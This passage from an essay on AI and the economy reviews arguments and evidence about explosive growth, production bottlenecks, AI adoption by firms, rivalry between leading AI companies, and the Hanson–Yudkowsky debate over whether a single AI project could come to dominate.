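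In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. Some inputs would be especially hard for machines to supply, such as more land, or nursing for patients who insist on a human even when a robot could do the job well.

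William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2018, looked for signs of such a transition in American data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he published in 2021, he argues that the main question is how well information can substitute for conventional inputs. If it substitutes well and is becoming cheaper quickly, several things should happen:

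- Productivity should grow faster and faster.
- Owners of capital should receive a rising share of income.
- Computers and software should make up a rising share of all capital.

Most of his tests did not point towards a transition, and the trends that did were slow, so he concluded that it was not near. His data came from before modern language models and provide little evidence about the years since, but the tests are worth repeating. The tests would be better at detecting an acceleration across the whole economy than the local explosion Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, which could begin and end between two sets of national accounts.

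### Adoption and finished products

Economists who expect bottlenecks predict that large gains in particular tasks will produce much smaller gains in finished products. Software is a good test because AI has improved at programming faster than at most jobs. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and there was no corresponding increase in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

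If coding really became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that coding was about 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting others to approve it. The downloads suggest a further limit, since people have only so much time to try new software. However, coding activity measures how much programmers do, not how much of it is useful, so some of the apparent gain may not be real. Download figures also leave out programs that companies write for their own use.

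The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on one question that the US Census Bureau repeats, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using it nearly five years later. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

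These figures fit Cowen's expectations better than they fit predictions of an immediate explosion. They are weaker evidence about the longer term, because new technologies often bring little measurable gain until firms have reorganised around them. Competition can also hide a gain. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount and passes the saving on to customers, profits don't change even though the industry has become more productive.

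### Rivalry between the leading companies

No AI company has been far ahead of its competitors for long, at least in public. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi said that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model anyone can download, scored 46.3 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Several companies can evidently build systems of broadly similar ability, though a difference in points does not show how many months one company is behind another.

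Their revenues are close as well. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when reports put OpenAI only somewhat above $40 billion. If the later figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI is right, it caught up within about two months. These numbers come largely from unnamed sources, and the two companies may not count revenue the same way, so the order could be wrong. It is fairly clear, though, that neither is far ahead.

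This record supports Hanson, but some company practices fit Yudkowsky's local case better. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model it had not released, so public rankings can miss a company's internal lead. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI also restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. OpenAI did this for safety, but as a result other companies can buy only a weaker product.

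Companies can refuse to sell to a rival. In August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it intended to cut off the coding company Cursor from its models because Cursor's new owner also develops AI. Hanson had assumed that innovators normally sell what they invent. They often do, but they have more reason to keep an invention the more it helps competitors improve their own AI. Cursor could still buy models from other companies, as Hanson would predict. This would no longer be possible if one company got far ahead.

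The companies also depend on many of the same suppliers. They need chips from a few manufacturers, and large amounts of computing power from cloud companies, some of which build competing models. A supplier that saw one customer about to outgrow everyone else could raise its prices, favour another customer or ask for a share of the company.

### Fast growth without a winner, and a winner without fast growth

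Economists can doubt that AI will bring rapid growth or that one project will dominate, and evidence for one doubt is often irrelevant to the other. Hanson doubts only that one project will dominate. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later view that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might at some point shift to much faster growth, most likely because of AI. Judging by past trends, he expects the shift to last roughly a decade and thinks another might follow within a year or two. He points out that in earlier transitions, such as the Industrial Revolution, large parts of the world accelerated together and no tiny part suddenly destroyed the rest.

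If an AI project produced 0.1 per cent of world output, and both it and the world economy doubled every three months, each would be 16 times as large after a year. That growth would be faster than any in history, but the project's share would still be 0.1 per cent. Conversely, a project could become dominant in an economy that was not growing. If it started with 0.1 per cent of output and doubled every year by taking customers from others, it would produce half of all output after about nine years.

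Most of the evidence on bottlenecks therefore doesn't bear on the competition premise. Even if AI can only double the world's output, one company might still own most of the AI, and slow growth would only give others longer to respond. The models do make one route to dominance less plausible, because an AI company that depends on scarce inputs has to share its gains with the owners of those inputs.

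A project might also gain much more power than its economic size would suggest. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of what the United States produced while it lasted, yet it gave the country the nuclear monopoly that Bostrom uses as his example. Calculations of economic growth don't account for such an invention. But the project depended on a state that already had the world's largest economy, with the factories and aircraft to make and deliver the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test, helped by spies who passed on knowledge the United States was trying to keep secret.

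A world without a single winner would not necessarily be safe for people either. Yudkowsky points out that in his global case, AIs could trade improvements with one another while humans, who cannot install them in their brains, fell behind. He compares humans to a country whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor while its neighbours grow rich. Hanson's argument would still hold, since no one AI would have outgrown all the others. People could share in the growth if they owned the machines, or the land and electricity the machines used, and if courts still enforced their ownership.
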